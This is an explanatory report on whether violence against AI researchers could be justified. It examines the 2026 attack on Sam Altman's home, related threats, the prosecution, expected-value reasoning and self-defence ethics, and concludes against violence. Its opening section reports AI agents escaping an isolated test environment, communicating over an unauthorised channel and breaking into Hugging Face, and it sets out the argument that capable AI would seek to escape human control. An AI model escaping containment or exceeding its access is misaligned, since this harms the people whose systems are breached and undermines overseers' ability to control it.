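# Whether violence against AI researchers could be justified to slow AI development

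## How the question arose

Some people who work on artificial intelligence, or campaign about it, believe that a sufficiently advanced AI system could kill everyone. A much smaller number have concluded that it would be right, or at least useful, to attack the people who build such systems. Almost everyone who has written about this conclusion rejects it, including most of those who accept the danger, though some of their reasons are much better than others. Those reasons have mattered more in practice since April 2026, when someone threw an incendiary device at the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

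### Why some people expect AI to kill everyone

*Extinction risk* here means the probability that advanced AI causes the death of all or nearly all humans. The case for worrying about it begins with the leading companies' open aim of building systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, including AI research. If a company succeeds, its systems can help design their successors, and the result may be a machine far more capable than any person or government. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, gave the argument its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014).

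On this view, the problem lies in how engineers make these systems. They start with a very large set of adjustable numbers, run the model on enormous amounts of text and on practice tasks, and adjust the numbers whenever the output scores badly. The resulting model behaves well on its training tasks, but engineers have not written down its goals, and training does not guarantee what those goals are. A model that has learned a goal close to the intended one may perform just as well in training but behave quite differently once it has more freedom. Researchers call this the alignment problem, and no one has a solution that the field accepts.

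An AI system with the wrong goals could kill people because nearly any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running, controls more resources and can't be corrected. A capable enough system would therefore have a reason to escape human control, almost whatever its goal. Humans could die because they stood in its way, or because it used the land and energy they depend on for something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that this is close to certain if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Many people who think the risk is lower still find it alarming. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside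 pandemics and nuclear war.

Part of this argument is no longer speculation. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for openly available models. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), the evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated over an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the intrusion. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that all laboratories agree on a common ceiling for their models' capability until they can monitor the models better. He thinks AI may help find improvements in the early stage of training as soon as 2027, and that development could then outpace the techniques for overseeing it. The worry Exame reports is loss of control, which is much less severe than extinction,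 but it is the step in the argument that sceptics used to call science fiction.

Sceptics still raise serious objections. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for helping to found modern machine learning, thinks large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence and expects engineers to build limits into whatever replaces them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that intelligence is not the same as power, and that institutions take decades to adopt new technology and can add controls as they do. Killing every human would also be much harder than doing humanity terrible damage, because people live on every continent. No experiment has shown whether a machine would try.

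Nobody has a good way to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023, the median respondent gave a probability of 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording, to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists gave a median probability of 3 per cent to extinction from AI by 2100, while forecasters with strong track records on other questions put it below 0.5 per cent. These estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, and the respondents had little to calibrate them against, so any argument that extinction risk justifies violence relies on a very uncertain number.

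### Four kinds of action

People who argue about this subject often talk past each other because they use "violence" for several different things. Four terms keep them apart.

*Private violence* is physical harm to people, or the threat of it, by individuals or groups without legal authority. *Sabotage* is deliberate damage to property, not meant to injure anyone. *State force* is coercion by a government under law or treaty, including military action. *Nonviolent direct action* is protest, legal or not, that harms no other person, such as blockades, sit-ins or hunger strikes.

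The distinctions between these categories matter in practice. A protester who chains himself to a company's door breaks the law but still belongs in the same category as a hunger striker. A government that shuts down a data centre under a treaty uses force, perhaps deadly force, but it answers to courts, voters and other states, unlike a man with a bomb. Sabotage is the hardest to separate from private violence, because the difference depends on what the person intended, and a fire can spread beyond its target. A San Francisco court is now hearing a dispute over that distinction.

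### From the Unabomber to 2025

Attacks on scientists in the name of stopping technology predate the current fear of AI. Between 1978 and 1995 Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor whom the FBI called the Unabomber, sent or planted sixteen bombs that killed three people and injured 23. His victims included a geneticist, a computer scientist and the owner of a computer shop. He pleaded guilty in 1998 and died in prison in 2023. He thought industrial society was incompatible with human freedom and dignity, and he opposed all of it rather than one technology in particular. Preventing extinction was not his main justification.

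A case from Mexico comes closer. In August 2011 a parcel bomb injured two academics at the Monterrey Institute of Technology, and a group that admired Kaczynski claimed responsibility. The group objected to nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. It said it feared, among other things, that self-copying machines would escape control and consume the living world. Eric Drexler, the engineer who had introduced that scenario in the 1980s, had by then publicly played it down and no longer thought it the main concern.

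The argument took its AI form online in the spring of 2023. On 29 March the magazine *TIME* published an article in which Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt to the training of the largest AI models, backed by state force. Some readers accused him of inciting violence. Others made what this report calls the *consistency charge*, that people who believe in a high extinction risk must either endorse violence or not mean what they say. Yudkowsky answered that he had asked for law and the force used to enforce it, and that individuals who attacked researchers would do wrong and save no one. Both sides have repeated versions of this exchange since.

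Campaign groups emerged in the same period. PauseAI, founded in 2023, wants governments to suspend development of the most advanced AI systems until safety work catches up. Stop AI wants to end that development altogether and has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. *WIRED* reported that in November 2025 OpenAI told employees to stay inside its San Francisco offices after a threat from someone who had been associated with Stop AI. The public account is based on a company message to staff, which suggests that OpenAI took the threat seriously but is poor evidence of what the person would have done. Duffy's CNN article *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* reports that Stop AI has since said it removed its co-founders over "provocative statements regarding violence" that year.

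### April 2026

Shortly before one in the morning on 6 April, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a member of the Indianapolis city council, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. The shooter left a note opposing data centres. Five days earlier, a city commission had approved the rezoning of land in Gibson's district for a $500 million data centre. Gibson supported the project, but many residents opposed it because of the water and electricity it would use and the pollution they expected. Police described the shooting as targeted, and the FBI joined the investigation. According to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), investigators had arrested no one by 24 October. Gibson said that "violence is never the answer". The attack appears to have been about the data centre and its effects on the people living nearby,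 and nothing in the public record connects it with extinction risk.

The attack on Altman's home followed on 10 April. Authorities allege that a 20-year-old from Texas threw an incendiary device at the property before dawn, setting part of an outer gate on fire. They allege that within the hour he went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break in, and threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. San Francisco police arrested him there. No one was hurt. Lozano and Oyekanmi reported in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) that the federal complaint describes a document in his possession that discussed the danger of AI to humanity and impending extinction, and threatened Altman. Police say it also called for killing AI executives and investors. If the prosecutors are right about who wrote it and why, this is the first attack of its kind in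 which the motive was fear of extinction from AI.

Two nights later there was gunfire near the same house. *Opposition Toward OpenAI Brings Two Violent Attacks on CEO's Home* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) counted it as a second attack on Altman. But according to the police report in the same article, a passenger fired a single round from a moving car. Officers traced the car, detained two people in their twenties, seized three firearms and booked both people for negligent discharge, meaning careless firing of a gun. Neither was booked for shooting at anyone, and the report gives no motive. The shooting may have had nothing to do with AI, and without further evidence it does not belong on a list of attacks on AI researchers.

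The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, judged that the Indianapolis shooting and the Altman attack both fit its definition of terrorism, according to Exame. That definition covers violence by people outside the state who intend to kill and to advance a political aim by frightening a wider public. The think tank found no link between the two attacks and no organisation behind them. The news agency AFP had reached the same view in the days after the attacks, in a report that The Straits Times published as *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech's figureheads*. Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer in international relations at the University of Bath, warned in that report against the phrase "lone wolf", though, because people like this are usually part of some online milieu.

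### The prosecution

The man accused of the attack on Altman's home faces state and federal charges. California prosecutors have brought eight charges, including attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at the house. The state charges carry penalties of 19 years to life, according to the Indian Express article *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home*. The two federal charges concern an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10 years, and damage to property by means of explosives, which carries up to 20. Gold noted in *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home held without bail* (2026) that the United States Attorney for the district also raised the possibility of charges related to domestic terrorism.

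The two sides disagree about what kind of act it was. Brooke Jenkins, the San Francisco district attorney, called it an attempt on Altman's life when she announced the charges, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). The defendant's public defender, Diamond Ward, calls it "a property crime, at best" and says prosecutors have inflated a vandalism case to please a billionaire. In the terms set out above, the state alleges private violence, while the defence's account of the act behind the attempted murder charge is closer to sabotage. The alleged threat at the headquarters would count as private violence on either account.

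They disagree about his state of mind too. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Ward told reporters that day he had been advocating peaceful measures against the danger of AI and had acted in a mental health crisis, and that the judge granted her request for an evaluation. At a bail hearing later in May, which Courthouse News covered in *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*, she said he had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. The prosecutor replied that the accused had planned for weeks and that only luck had prevented deaths. Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that the accused might be seriously ill but kept him in custody because he found clear and convincing evidence of a danger to the public.

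Maxwell wrote in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) that police were trying in June to identify a woman who had made a phone call on the accused man's behalf before the attack, in case he had help. This line of inquiry should not count as evidence of a conspiracy.

At a hearing on 8 July, the court learned that the defendant has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which can replace prosecution with treatment. The defence said it was not seeking diversion for now. Ward said that the defendant had been in acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment. The judge set the preliminary hearing, at which a court decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial, for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Exame's summary of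 the case in late October lists his state and federal pleas of not guilty and mentions no trial or verdict. So every part of the claim that a belief about extinction moved a sane man to attempt murder is still an allegation, and anyone basing a theory of radicalisation on this case should take that into account.

### Threats since the attack

*The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), published in the *Wall Street Journal* in July, drew on police records to describe several threats against employees of OpenAI and of Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. On 15 April, five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man came into Anthropic's building and told a guard that one of the company's executives was going to be killed and that he needed to warn someone. The episode ended without violence or an arrest. Also in April, a man who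 had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened the children of its employees as punishment for something he accused the company of stealing.

In the most recent case, a man in South Korea sent Claude messages on 24 November threatening to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic passed them to the FBI, which asked the South Korean police for help. On 2 December officers searched his flat and found no explosives. He told them that Claude's answers had frustrated him and that he had been joking. Police did not formally book him but had not ruled out charges, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI After Man Told Claude He Would 'Blow Up'*.

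Under the definition above, a threat to kill is private violence even if the person making it never meant to carry it out, and the people threatened cannot know whether he did. But the recorded motives vary. One man complained of theft, another complained of a chatbot's replies, and the visitor in April said he had come to deliver a warning. Of the 2026 incidents described here, the attack on Altman's home is the only one that published evidence links to the fear of extinction.

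### Who condemned the attack and who praised it

OpenAI welcomed "a good faith debate" about AI and said that violence against anyone has no place in a democracy, regardless of which lab they work for or which side they take. Within hours, Altman published a blog post with a photograph of his husband and child, hoping it would deter the next attacker. He asked people to calm their language and tactics, and acknowledged that fear and anxiety about AI are justified.

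The organisations that warn most loudly about AI immediately condemned the attack. Lozano and Oyekanmi reported that Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, rejected "violence and intimidation of any kind" in the debate about AI. The institute's open letter of March 2023 had asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

PauseAI had more to explain, because the accused had used its public forum on Discord, a chat platform. The group said that he had no role in it, had joined the forum about two years earlier and had posted about 34 messages. None openly called for violence, though one was flagged as ambiguous. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told Duffy that the group exists to give people a peaceful and democratic way to act on their worries and that the attack was the opposite of everything it stands for.

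Stop AI said that the accused had asked on its forum whether talk of violence would get him banned, and that he posted nothing more after being told it would. Speaking for the group, Valerie Sizemore told AFP that violence would not help and urged people to take nonviolent action. The groups giving these accounts have an obvious interest in distancing themselves from the man, but they also volunteered unflattering details, such as the flagged message and the removal of Stop AI's founders.

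The praise came mostly from little-known people. Duffy found that several X users called the attack justified, and one called the attacker a hero alongside the man accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024. A member of an anti-AI group on Reddit predicted that such episodes would become much more common if the push for AI continued. The Straits Times reported that many commentators on TikTok played down or defended the attacks. Neither report counts the posts, so we can't tell from them how widespread the sentiment is. In the only Reddit comment that Duffy quotes at any length, the writer complains that AI is turning human life into a commodity and does not mention extinction.

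## The argument from extreme stakes

Most of the people who cheered the attack on Altman's home gave no argument for it. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was most alarmed by Instagram comments from the general public, whose reasons he thought had nothing to do with extinction. But people keep attributing an argument for violence to those who do fear extinction, and we should state it properly because some replies to it are much better than others.

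The *stakes argument* is the claim that a danger to everyone's life would justify violence against those who create it. It needs five premises.

| Premise | Reply in brief | Section |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The extinction risk from AI is high. | Estimates run from below 0.5 per cent to near certainty, and nobody has a good way to choose between them. | "How the question arose" |
| 2. AI developers create that risk. | Each contributes a small part and hardly any intend harm, so it is doubtful that they have lost their right not to be harmed. | "Whether AI researchers could be legitimate targets of self-defence" |
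| 3. Harming them would lower the risk. | Others would carry on the work, and the backlash could raise the risk. | "Whether violence would slow AI" and "What violence does to a cause" |
| 4. Nothing less harmful would do. | Law, treaties and peaceful protest are all still available. | "State force, sabotage and nonviolent protest" |
| 5. No moral rule forbids it. | Most people's ethics forbid killing even for a very good end. | "Whether violence is wrong even if it would work" |

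Anyone who accepts all five premises will find the conclusion hard to avoid, but rejecting any one of them is enough to avoid it. A person can be completely convinced of the first two and still think violence would be useless and wrong. "Whether warnings of extinction encourage violence" discusses whether it is dangerous to state premise 1 in public.

### Who makes the argument

The people who spell out the stakes argument are usually critics who don't believe its first premise. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, published just after the attack, gives one of the fullest versions. It says that most AI risk campaigners are utilitarians, who judge an act by the total good and harm it produces. For a utilitarian, a larger harm warrants a more extreme response. So if petitions and lobbying fail while the companies keep building, the author sees nothing in the campaigners' ethics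 that rules out force, and calls their outlook an ideology with "no logical ceiling on justified action". The author grants that their condemnations of the attack come across as sincere, but asks what they would do if democracy proved too slow.

In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, Garry Tan, who runs the prominent start-up investor Y Combinator, calls the attack the "predictable endpoint" of the same ideology. This is a claim about what the belief causes, and it could be true even if the belief does not justify violence. Tan also calls the accused a member of PauseAI, but Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the group denies this.

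On social media, the argument mostly appears as the consistency charge that Yudkowsky faced in 2023. Mowshowitz collected about a dozen examples. One user told campaigners to have the courage of their convictions or be quiet. Another called people cowards if they believed all this but were unwilling to be violent. A third asked Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, why she was posting online when she could be attacking a data centre. Mowshowitz describes this as a trap, because campaigners who endorse violence are treated as a menace the authorities must stop, while those who condemn it are dismissed as frauds.

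A few people have apparently believed the argument. If the man accused of attacking Altman's home wrote the document that Lozano and Oyekanmi described, and was well enough to mean it, he accepted something like all five premises. Kaczynski fits less closely because extinction was not his main concern. According to Tech Policy Press' *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, he justified his bombs as a way to destroy modern technology before it led humanity to disaster.

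In *You can't trust violence*, an essay from April 2026, a campaigner claims that people who fear extinction have been solidly against violence, and that the calls for it in their name come from others. The claim fits most of the record but is slightly overstated. In 2025, the same campaigner had phoned AI companies to warn them about a former leader of Stop AI who had disappeared after hinting at violence against OpenAI.

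### A question on LessWrong

The most useful public exchange about the charge took place in 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where people have debated the danger of AI since the late 2000s. A user asked why violence against AI labs was taboo there when it seemed to follow from what many members believed. The user counted coordinated cyberattacks as violence, so the question was partly about sabotage. One member replied that he had only heard this argument from people attributing it to someone else.

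The user's best point was that hardly anyone is a pacifist. People accept force from the police, and most think it was right to fight Nazi Germany. The user asked how, if force is ever right, it could be wrong to use it to prevent human extinction. Several members answered that the taboo covers all private violence and isn't specific to AI, and that people who think their own case is the exception are nearly always mistaken and nearly always make things worse. One asked whether the user would say the same of ethical vegans, many of whom think farms do enormous wrong but do not attack farmers. The user said extinction is worse than anything that happens on a farm. That may be so, but the vegans still show that people can sincerely believe something is an enormous wrong without using violence to stop it.

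The user then argued that an attack would not have to stop AI, because a delay might give researchers enough time to solve alignment or governments enough time to reach an agreement. A member guessed that a very successful cyber attack might gain a week and would set diplomacy back by years, though nobody had evidence for either figure. If the purpose of a delay is to allow time for diplomacy, the calculation has to include the damage to diplomacy, which the user had left out.

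A better exchange concerned people who think extinction is almost certain. The user had said that for them any act with some chance of success must be worth trying. The same member asked where the remaining hope comes from. Someone who puts the risk at 95 per cent must have some idea of how the other 5 per cent could come about. If it mostly involves governments reaching an agreement, or companies starting to take the danger seriously, then an attack that makes either less likely reduces the small chance of survival. Extreme pessimism is therefore a reason to be more careful with that chance.

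The user also mentioned Julius Caesar and Archduke Franz Ferdinand as proof that private killers can change history. They can, but changing it in the direction they want is much harder. Caesar's assassins meant to save the Roman Republic but helped to end it.

Not everyone in the exchange rejected violence under all conditions. One member conceded that if humanity would certainly die without a violent act, and the act would probably work, this would count strongly in its favour, but added that such clarity is extremely unlikely in practice and that anyone who thinks they have it is probably wrong. Another reported private conversations with several people in the community who admitted, after some persuasion, that they would "push the nuclear button" if they knew it would work, and that they would never say so publicly. This anecdote comes from an anonymous account and concerns a hypothetical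 case that assumes premise 3 is true, but it gives some support to the critics' suspicion that public condemnations leave something out. It suggests that a few people reject the conclusion only because they reject premise 3.

### Replies to the consistency charge

Yudkowsky replied to the charge at length in April 2026, after the attack on Altman's home. He first argued that whether superhuman AI would kill everyone depends on how such machines would work and whether anyone could control them. Using the belief to argue for violence has no bearing on whether it is true. He is clearly right, but his point only answers people who treat the danger of the belief as evidence against it. The Dossier article makes the more careful claim that believers are logically committed to violence whether or not they are right about AI.

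His other reply to that claim was that desperation does not make an act effective. He asked how certain parents would have to be that their child had terminal cancer before they started killing puppies. Their certainty doesn't matter, because killing puppies does not cure cancer. His co-author Nate Soares made the same point in a line that Mowshowitz quotes: "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones."

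One reader objected that the comparison is too easy. Puppies have nothing to do with cancer, but AI executives and researchers obviously have something to do with AI, so a person drawn to violence would not recognise his own reasoning in the example. This is a good objection, because the comparison shows that a terrible threat doesn't make a terrible act a remedy, but not whether violence against AI researchers would help. Yudkowsky argues separately that it wouldn't, mainly because other people would continue the work. He asks his critics to imagine a headline saying he had been arrested for attacking an AI company, and to consider whether it would convince them that superintelligence was never going to happen.

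His historical comparison is more convincing. In 1945 many people thought that if every country acquired nuclear weapons, someone would eventually use them and their own families would die. They did not attack the owners of uranium companies to show that they were serious. They could see that attacks would not change countries' incentives to build bombs, so they worked on international controls instead. Another reader pointed out that those controls came only after Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis, and wondered whether AI would need a catastrophe first. That is a real worry about treaties, but it does not support the charge of inconsistency, since nobody thinks the people who feared nuclear war in 1945 were pretending.

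Yudkowsky also noticed that some people who taunt campaigners for not being violent are enthusiasts for faster AI development. He argued that if they expected violence to slow AI down, they would fear it rather than ask for it. This is weak evidence about what violence would do, because people who write insults on the internet have seldom thought through the consequences. It is still sensible advice for a young person who is taunted this way.

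After the attack, some critics complained that campaigners had called violence ineffective without also calling it immoral, as though they would support it if it worked. Mowshowitz, who thinks violence would be immoral even if it were effective, considers this an absurd standard. He thinks people dwell on effectiveness because it is the part that isn't obvious. He is probably right about their reason. Someone tempted by the stakes argument has often already set the moral rule aside, but there is some chance of changing his mind about premise 3. Still, a person who objects to violence only because it would fail could lose that objection if circumstances changed, so campaigners are better off giving both reasons.

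The charge persuades many people despite its poor logic. *If you really believed X, you would do violence about it*, a short post on LessWrong, suggests that this is because it rests on a sensible habit. Ideas that call for drastic action are often dangerous, so it is reasonable to be suspicious of them before examining the details. The author objects that the habit misfires here, because most people who absorb the whole set of ideas about AI risk do not become violent. A commenter listed what else would have to be true before the belief led to violence: that the violence a person is capable of would make a real difference, that the people within reach are responsible for the danger or able to affect it, and that no backlash would make the outcome more likely.

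The charge is right that behaviour is evidence of belief. If someone said the world was ending and changed nothing about their life, it would be reasonable to doubt them. But the relevant behaviour is whatever would make sense if the belief were true, and that can involve sacrifice without violence. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly, and was prepared to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth rather than promise not to criticise the company. That is much better evidence of sincerity than a firebombing, because a person who was angry, ill or looking for fame might also throw a firebomb.

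### Why higher stakes do not help

The stakes argument rests on simple arithmetic that deserves a serious answer. The *expected value* of an act is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. About 8 billion people are alive, so an act that lowered the extinction risk by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation (8 billion divided by a million). By this reasoning, almost any crime could seem justified if it reduced the risk even slightly.

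An act that can lower the risk of extinction can also raise it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has a 40 per cent chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 60 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. With 8 billion people alive, a change of one in a million amounts to 8,000 lives in expectation. The expected gain is then 0.4 × 8,000 = 3,200 lives, and the expected loss is 0.6 × 8,000 = 4,800 lives. The attack therefore causes a net expected loss of 1,600 lives, not counting the people it hurts directly.

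The general formula is

expected lives saved = N × d × (p − q) − h

where N is the number of lives at stake, d is the size of the change in risk, p is the chance that the act lowers the risk, q is the chance that it raises it, and h is the direct harm. The stakes enter only through N. If p is smaller than q, a larger N makes the result worse. Someone who adds future generations to the sum and puts a trillion lives at stake, with the other numbers unchanged, gets an expected loss of 200,000 lives in place of 1,600. No value of N turns the loss into a gain.

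If p were greater than q, large stakes would favour the argument, because a big enough N would outweigh any direct harm h, and someone who counted only lives would see no reason to hold back. So the arithmetic depends on whether p is greater than q, and that depends on how companies, governments and the public would react to an attack. A belief that AI will probably kill everyone is not evidence about those reactions. The person who feels the stakes most strongly has no special knowledge of them, and may be in a bad state to judge them.

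The possible reduction in risk and the possible increase may also differ in size. If an attack had a 40 per cent chance of reducing the risk and a 60 per cent chance of increasing it, it would break even only if the possible reduction were one and a half times as large as the possible increase. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, another essay from the same community, gives many reasons to expect the increase to be larger, mostly involving backlash. It also argues that people who consider extinction almost inevitable still have something to lose, since even a rise in its probability from 98 to 99 per cent would be catastrophic. Among 8 billion people, that one percentage point comes to 80 million expected deaths.

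A positive answer is also not enough, because Premise 4 requires the attack to do better than anything else the same person could do, and someone imprisoned for an attack can do very little else. Suppose a campaigner's lawful work has a 51 per cent chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 49 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. These odds are again invented, and they are modest. The campaigner still saves 160 lives in expectation, and can do the work again next year.

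### Tiny chances of vast outcomes

Philosophers disagree about whether a one-in-a-million effect should govern what anyone does, and their disagreement predates the present alarm about AI. The tiny number is the difference that one person's act could make, and it is just as tiny for a voter or a letter-writer. It is separate from the chance of extinction, and someone who puts that chance at 10 per cent is not relying on a remote possibility.

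The usual illustration of the problem is *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. You don't believe him, but however small a probability you give his story, he can name a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Most people think a rule that requires them to hand it over must be faulty.

It is hard to say where the fault in this argument lies, because the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every response to it is uncomfortable. Suppose someone exchanges a certain good outcome for a 99.9 per cent chance of a vastly better one, which looks like a good trade, and then keeps making similar trades. After 10,000 trades, the chance of getting anything is about one in 22,000, although every trade seemed to be an improvement. One can accept the final gamble. One can refuse some trade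 along the way, and so give up an immense gain to avoid a slight increase in risk. Or one can deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Philosophers have defended each of these responses.

Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argued that physics limits how much value any decision could create, unless our present understanding of physics is badly wrong. This limit rules out infinite rewards, but it is high enough to allow enormous ones. *Longtermism* is the view that influencing the distant future is a leading moral priority, because most of the people who will ever live may live then. Masrani (2020), in *Against longtermism*, objected that its supporters could argue against funding any other charitable cause by "fiddling with the numbers". Someone could do the same to argue for attacking a researcher, or against it, since a tiny chance that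 the attack makes extinction more likely is multiplied by the same enormous stakes.

The connection with violence is clearest in a thought experiment by Olle Häggström, a Swedish professor of mathematical statistics. His book *Here Be Dragons* (2016) challenges the common view that scientific progress is automatically good (see the review by Bergström, 2016). It discusses Bostrom's conclusion that a minuscule reduction in the risk of existential catastrophe can matter more than saving a million lives. Häggström found no flaw in the reasoning but was appalled at the idea of politicians taking it literally. He imagined the head of the CIA telling the president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon, with a one-in-a-million chance of success, and that nobody knows who or where he is. A president who accepted Bostrom's argument might conclude that it was worth killing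 everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

If only people now alive count, removing a one-in-a-million threat of extinction saves about 8,000 lives in expectation, while the attack kills more than 80 million, so the attack is monstrous even by the standard of expected lives saved. It saves more lives than it takes only if the president also counts people who might live in the future. Bostrom once used a figure of 10,000 trillion future lives, and a millionth of that is 10 billion. The case for the attack therefore depends on counting lives that may never exist, and a person can worry about extinction in the next few decades without counting them.

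Häggström suggested that destroying Germany would probably raise the risk of global nuclear war by more than one in a million, which is the point about p and q again. But he did not trust political leaders to see this, and he ultimately relied on a *side constraint*, an absolute rule that some acts are off limits however much future value is at stake.

Torres, a philosopher who used to support work on existential risk and became one of longtermism's harshest critics, took up the example in a short book in 2021. Torres worried that not everyone would accept Häggström's absolute rule. Someone who took the point of view of the universe might regard the death of a country as a small loss if it secured trillions of future lives. Belfield (2021), in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, replied that this is an old objection to every theory that judges acts by their results, and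 that longtermism doesn't depend on such a theory. A person can care a great deal about future generations and still think some acts are wrong even when done for their sake. *Remarks about longtermism inspired by Torres's 'Against Longtermism'* adds that Torres often conflates longtermism with a particular form of technological utopianism, though it expresses some sympathy with the complaint because early longtermists overemphasised those ideas.

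Belfield is right that longtermists can accept side constraints, but some may not, and the fact that other theories have the same difficulty does not remove it. He also says that longtermists needn't rely on tiny probabilities, because the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and good policies might reduce existential risk by 1 to 10 per cent. That is a fair answer to Pascal's mugging, but the argument from extreme stakes becomes more tempting when the probabilities are large enough to take seriously. However, Belfield is thinking of policies such as arms control, and a government negotiating a treaty can affect the risk in ways that someone with a firebomb cannot.

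## Whether AI researchers could be legitimate targets of self-defence

Most people think you may kill an attacker, but not a bystander, if that is the only way to survive. The stakes argument places the people who build AI in the same category as attackers. Its second premise, that they create the danger, isn't enough to justify this, because a person can help create a danger without losing the right not to be killed. Philosophers have developed detailed theories of when someone loses that right, but they had murderers, soldiers and runaway cars in mind, so applying their theories to programmers takes some work.

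### The driver in the meadow

Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, started from a case in which a truck heads towards you in a meadow. It turns when you turn, and you can see that the driver is a man who has long hated you. You can't outrun the truck, but you have an anti-tank gun. Thomson thought it obvious that you may blow up the truck, although this kills the driver.

Her verdict depends on several conditions. One is *liability to defensive harm*, which a person incurs by losing, through their own conduct, the right not to be harmed in defence of others. The driver has lost that right, so killing him does him no wrong. Liability is not the same as deserving to die. *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (McMahan, 2005) points out that if someone deserves death, there is a reason to kill him even when his death isn't necessary, and liability gives no such reason. So even justified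 anger at AI companies has no bearing on whether anyone may attack their staff in defence of others. *The Morality of Defensive Force* (Quong, 2020) also separates liability from permission, since harming a liable person can still be wrong, all things considered.

*Necessity* means that no less harmful act would avert the threat. If you could stop the driver by waving the gun and shouting, you would have to do that instead. *Proportionality* means that the harm done is not excessive in relation to the harm averted. You may not kill a man to stop him from stealing your hat, even if nothing else would stop him. *Imminence* means that the attack has begun or is about to begin. If the driver has only told his friends that he will run you down next spring, you would have to call the police instead. A *reasonable prospect of success* means that the act has a real chance of averting the threat.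 Shooting the driver's brother would fail this condition because it would not stop the truck.

Not everyone accepts the last two conditions. Many legal scholars treat imminence as a rough test of necessity, since people can usually find another way to deal with a threat that is still far off. The usual counterexample to requiring imminence is a woman who knows that her husband will one day murder her and who can neither leave nor get protection. Some philosophers covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) also reject the success condition. They think that a doomed victim may fight back even if it achieves nothing, in defence of his honour or as a protest. But the victims in their examples are surrounded and have nothing left to lose, whereas someone who attacks an AI researcher with no hope of stopping AI still has a lot to lose, including whatever chance remains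 that other people will stop it.

Anyone who claims necessity must also compare how much each option reduces the danger with how much harm it does, and to whom. Suppose a victim can save himself either by breaking his attacker's arm or by injuring a bystander less seriously. McMahan, in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, argued that he should break the arm, even though this does more harm, because the attacker is liable and the bystander is not. He credits Seth Lazar's article *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012) with working this out in more detail. The options also differ in how likely they are to work. If killing an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of saving you and breaking his arm has a 10 per cent chance, killing him probably counts as necessary. If breaking his arm has a 70 per cent chance, perhaps killing him doesn't.

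### How a person becomes liable

Thomson had the most permissive of the main theories. She changed the truck case so that a villain has injected the driver with a drug that makes him temporarily insane. In another case, a villain pushes a man off a cliff, and he will crush you unless you deflect him onto the road below. Neither man is at fault, and the second isn't doing anything, but she thought you may kill either of them. Each man will violate your right that he not kill you unless you kill him, she argued, so he has no right that you not kill him. She also thought that a third party may usually do for you whatever you may do for yourself. Anyone who attacks an AI researcher to save humanity needs a principle like this, because he is mainly claiming to defend other people.

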